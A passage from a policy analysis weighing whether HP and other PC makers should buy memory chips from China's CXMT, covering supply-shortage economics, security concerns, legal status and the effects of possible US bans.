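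The manufacturer would also run a large risk of being caught. The hidden circuit would have to be part of the chip's design, so it would be in millions of chips that any competitor or intelligence agency could buy and examine under a microscope. No case of a DRAM maker doing this appears to be publicly known.

Storage drives deserve more suspicion because each contains a small processor with its own software. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described spyware that rewrote the software inside hard drives. A drive from YMTC would therefore need closer checking than a memory chip from CXMT. Akhter argues that China can gain leverage without tampering, through hardware that works as it should.

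### Arguments for allowing purchases

The shortage has made electronics more expensive for American consumers. Khanna's letter cites price rises of 15 to 25 percent at some companies and a forecast of 22 percent fewer phones under $400. Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices in June.

ChinaTalk calculates that giving CXMT free access to the American market could increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by over 25 percent. It compares CXMT's 240,000 wafers a month with 957,000 for the big three, after subtracting HBM from both. The calculation treats CXMT's output as new supply, but CXMT already sells all of it, so any chips HP gained would come at the expense of other buyers.

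ChinaTalk calls the calculation naive. It accepts that CXMT's capacity is taken, but suggests that the big three might charge HP less if HP could credibly threaten to buy from CXMT. It estimates that price increases could be 5 to 15 percent smaller. Even if that is read generously to mean that memory itself would cost 15 percent less, the saving on a 16-gigabyte notebook would be about $36. Apple's reported failure to get a discount suggests that the threat doesn't work well during a shortage.

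Akhter is right that the same lack of spare chips prevents CXMT from bringing quick relief. But if American companies can buy very little from CXMT, their purchases can't do much of the harm Akhter fears. Both the benefits and the risks of buying from CXMT will grow once it has chips to spare.

A second argument for allowing purchases is that foreign rivals will buy the chips anyway. Lenovo already uses them, and a rule that covered only American companies would leave Asus and Acer free to do the same. In May, The Wire China quoted Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis as saying that interest was growing in the United States too, though he expected geopolitics to make American companies hesitate. The senators answer that an order from Apple would benefit CXMT beyond the revenue, because it would influence other buyers. Akhter supports this with a note from Citi analysts, who called Apple's interest a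 strong validation of CXMT's reliability. An order from HP would carry less weight with other buyers, as would one kept secret.

Supporters also point out that chips in products sold abroad pose little direct risk to Americans. Apple offered to use CXMT's memory only in devices for China, and Evans notes that this would free up its other suppliers' memory for customers elsewhere. ChinaTalk first recommends allowing purchases only for the Chinese market, but ends by ranking that option below allowing them more broadly.

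The senators doubt that such a limit would last. Once Apple has approved a chip, they write, the company could extend the chip's use worldwide with one purchasing decision. The same is roughly true of notebooks if the versions for different countries share a main board. Keeping the chips out of the United States does not address the senators' other objection, that CXMT gains the same revenue and reputation wherever Apple sells the device.

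Finally, no law forbids the purchases. Stanciuc stresses this, writing that Lutnick has a strong opinion but no way to enforce it. The lack of a ban is a good reason for HP to think it is allowed to buy the chips, but a weak argument about what the law should be. The legal position could also change quickly. Akhter writes that the US government removed CXMT from a draft of the Entity List in 2024, and that an interagency review has since approved adding it, though the Commerce Department has not published the listing.

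### The response from CXMT and China

CXMT denies any military ties in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, as Tom's Hardware reported. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an opinion article presenting the suit as resistance to groundless American "tech bullying".

The South China Morning Post has a commercial connection to the dispute, though it is not state media. Its report, *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*, discloses that the newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which is suing over its own Pentagon listing and won a temporary reprieve from a lobbying restriction in July. Alibaba is also a CXMT shareholder and customer.

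China could also retaliate against new US restrictions. Akhter points to China's 2023 restrictions on Micron, which many observers took as a response to American export controls. Akhter concludes that holding back doesn't protect American companies, because Beijing acts when it suits its own industrial plans. The Micron case only partly supports this, because if the restrictions were retaliation, American policy did affect their timing. HP has a lot to lose from a similar measure because its contract manufacturers run large factories in China.

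### What each policy would do to the three PC makers

| Policy | HP | Asus and Acer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave purchases alone | Can buy whatever CXMT will sell it; the planned federal purchasing ban still applies from December 2027 | Same |
| Ban sales in the United States | Little immediate change, because it reportedly sells these models elsewhere | Same |
| Ban American companies from buying, worldwide | Would have to stop using CXMT everywhere | Could continue, though the rule might cover their American subsidiaries |
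| Joint ban with allies | Would have to stop, as would its rivals in those markets | Would have to stop in participating countries, and everywhere if Taiwan banned purchases by its own companies |

Allowing the purchases would probably change little in 2027, because CXMT's lack of spare chips already limits them. ChinaTalk suggests allowing them during the shortage and shutting CXMT out later, which might leave the company with debts and idle plants. ChinaTalk admits this is a severe oversimplification. A practical problem with the plan is that HP has little reason to spend two quarters testing a supplier if it expects the government to ban that supplier a year later. Apple presumably asked for its assurance to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

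HP, Asus and Acer reportedly already keep CXMT's memory out of the machines they sell in America. Cotton's proposed ban on American sales would make this a legal requirement, and the companies would need stricter controls on spare parts and returned machines. The ban could disrupt Lenovo more if any of its American models contain CXMT's memory.

A ban on American companies buying CXMT memory anywhere in the world would hurt HP more than Asus or Acer. The loss would be small today, but in a glut Asus and Acer could use CXMT's offers to negotiate lower prices from Samsung, and HP could not. HP's Taiwanese contract manufacturers could still buy the chips unless the ban also covered finished products. The senators asked Apple to accept a similar limit voluntarily, and HP could do the same.

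Adding CXMT to the Entity List would also affect all three companies by making it harder for CXMT to expand. Past listings have had very different effects. Fujian Jinhua stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018, while SMIC, listed in December 2020, is still operating. A severe listing would reduce the global DRAM supply, and HP would pay more for Samsung's chips even if it had never bought from CXMT. According to CSIS, the big three have warned that government intervention could harm the market over time. *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (박, 2026) reports that Micron has nonetheless lobbied against Chinese suppliers.

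Joint action with allies would spread the burden more evenly among PC brands but would be the hardest policy to arrange. Moolenaar and Whitesides named South Korea, Japan and the European Union as partners. They didn't name Taiwan, although Asus, Acer and the largest notebook manufacturers are based there. By joining, South Korea would protect Samsung and SK Hynix from a competitor but expose their Chinese plants to retaliation. European carmakers and industrial companies are very sensitive to price, and MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* warns that they could come to depend on Chinese memory. That gives European governments a reason to act early, before a ban becomes too expensive for their manufacturers.
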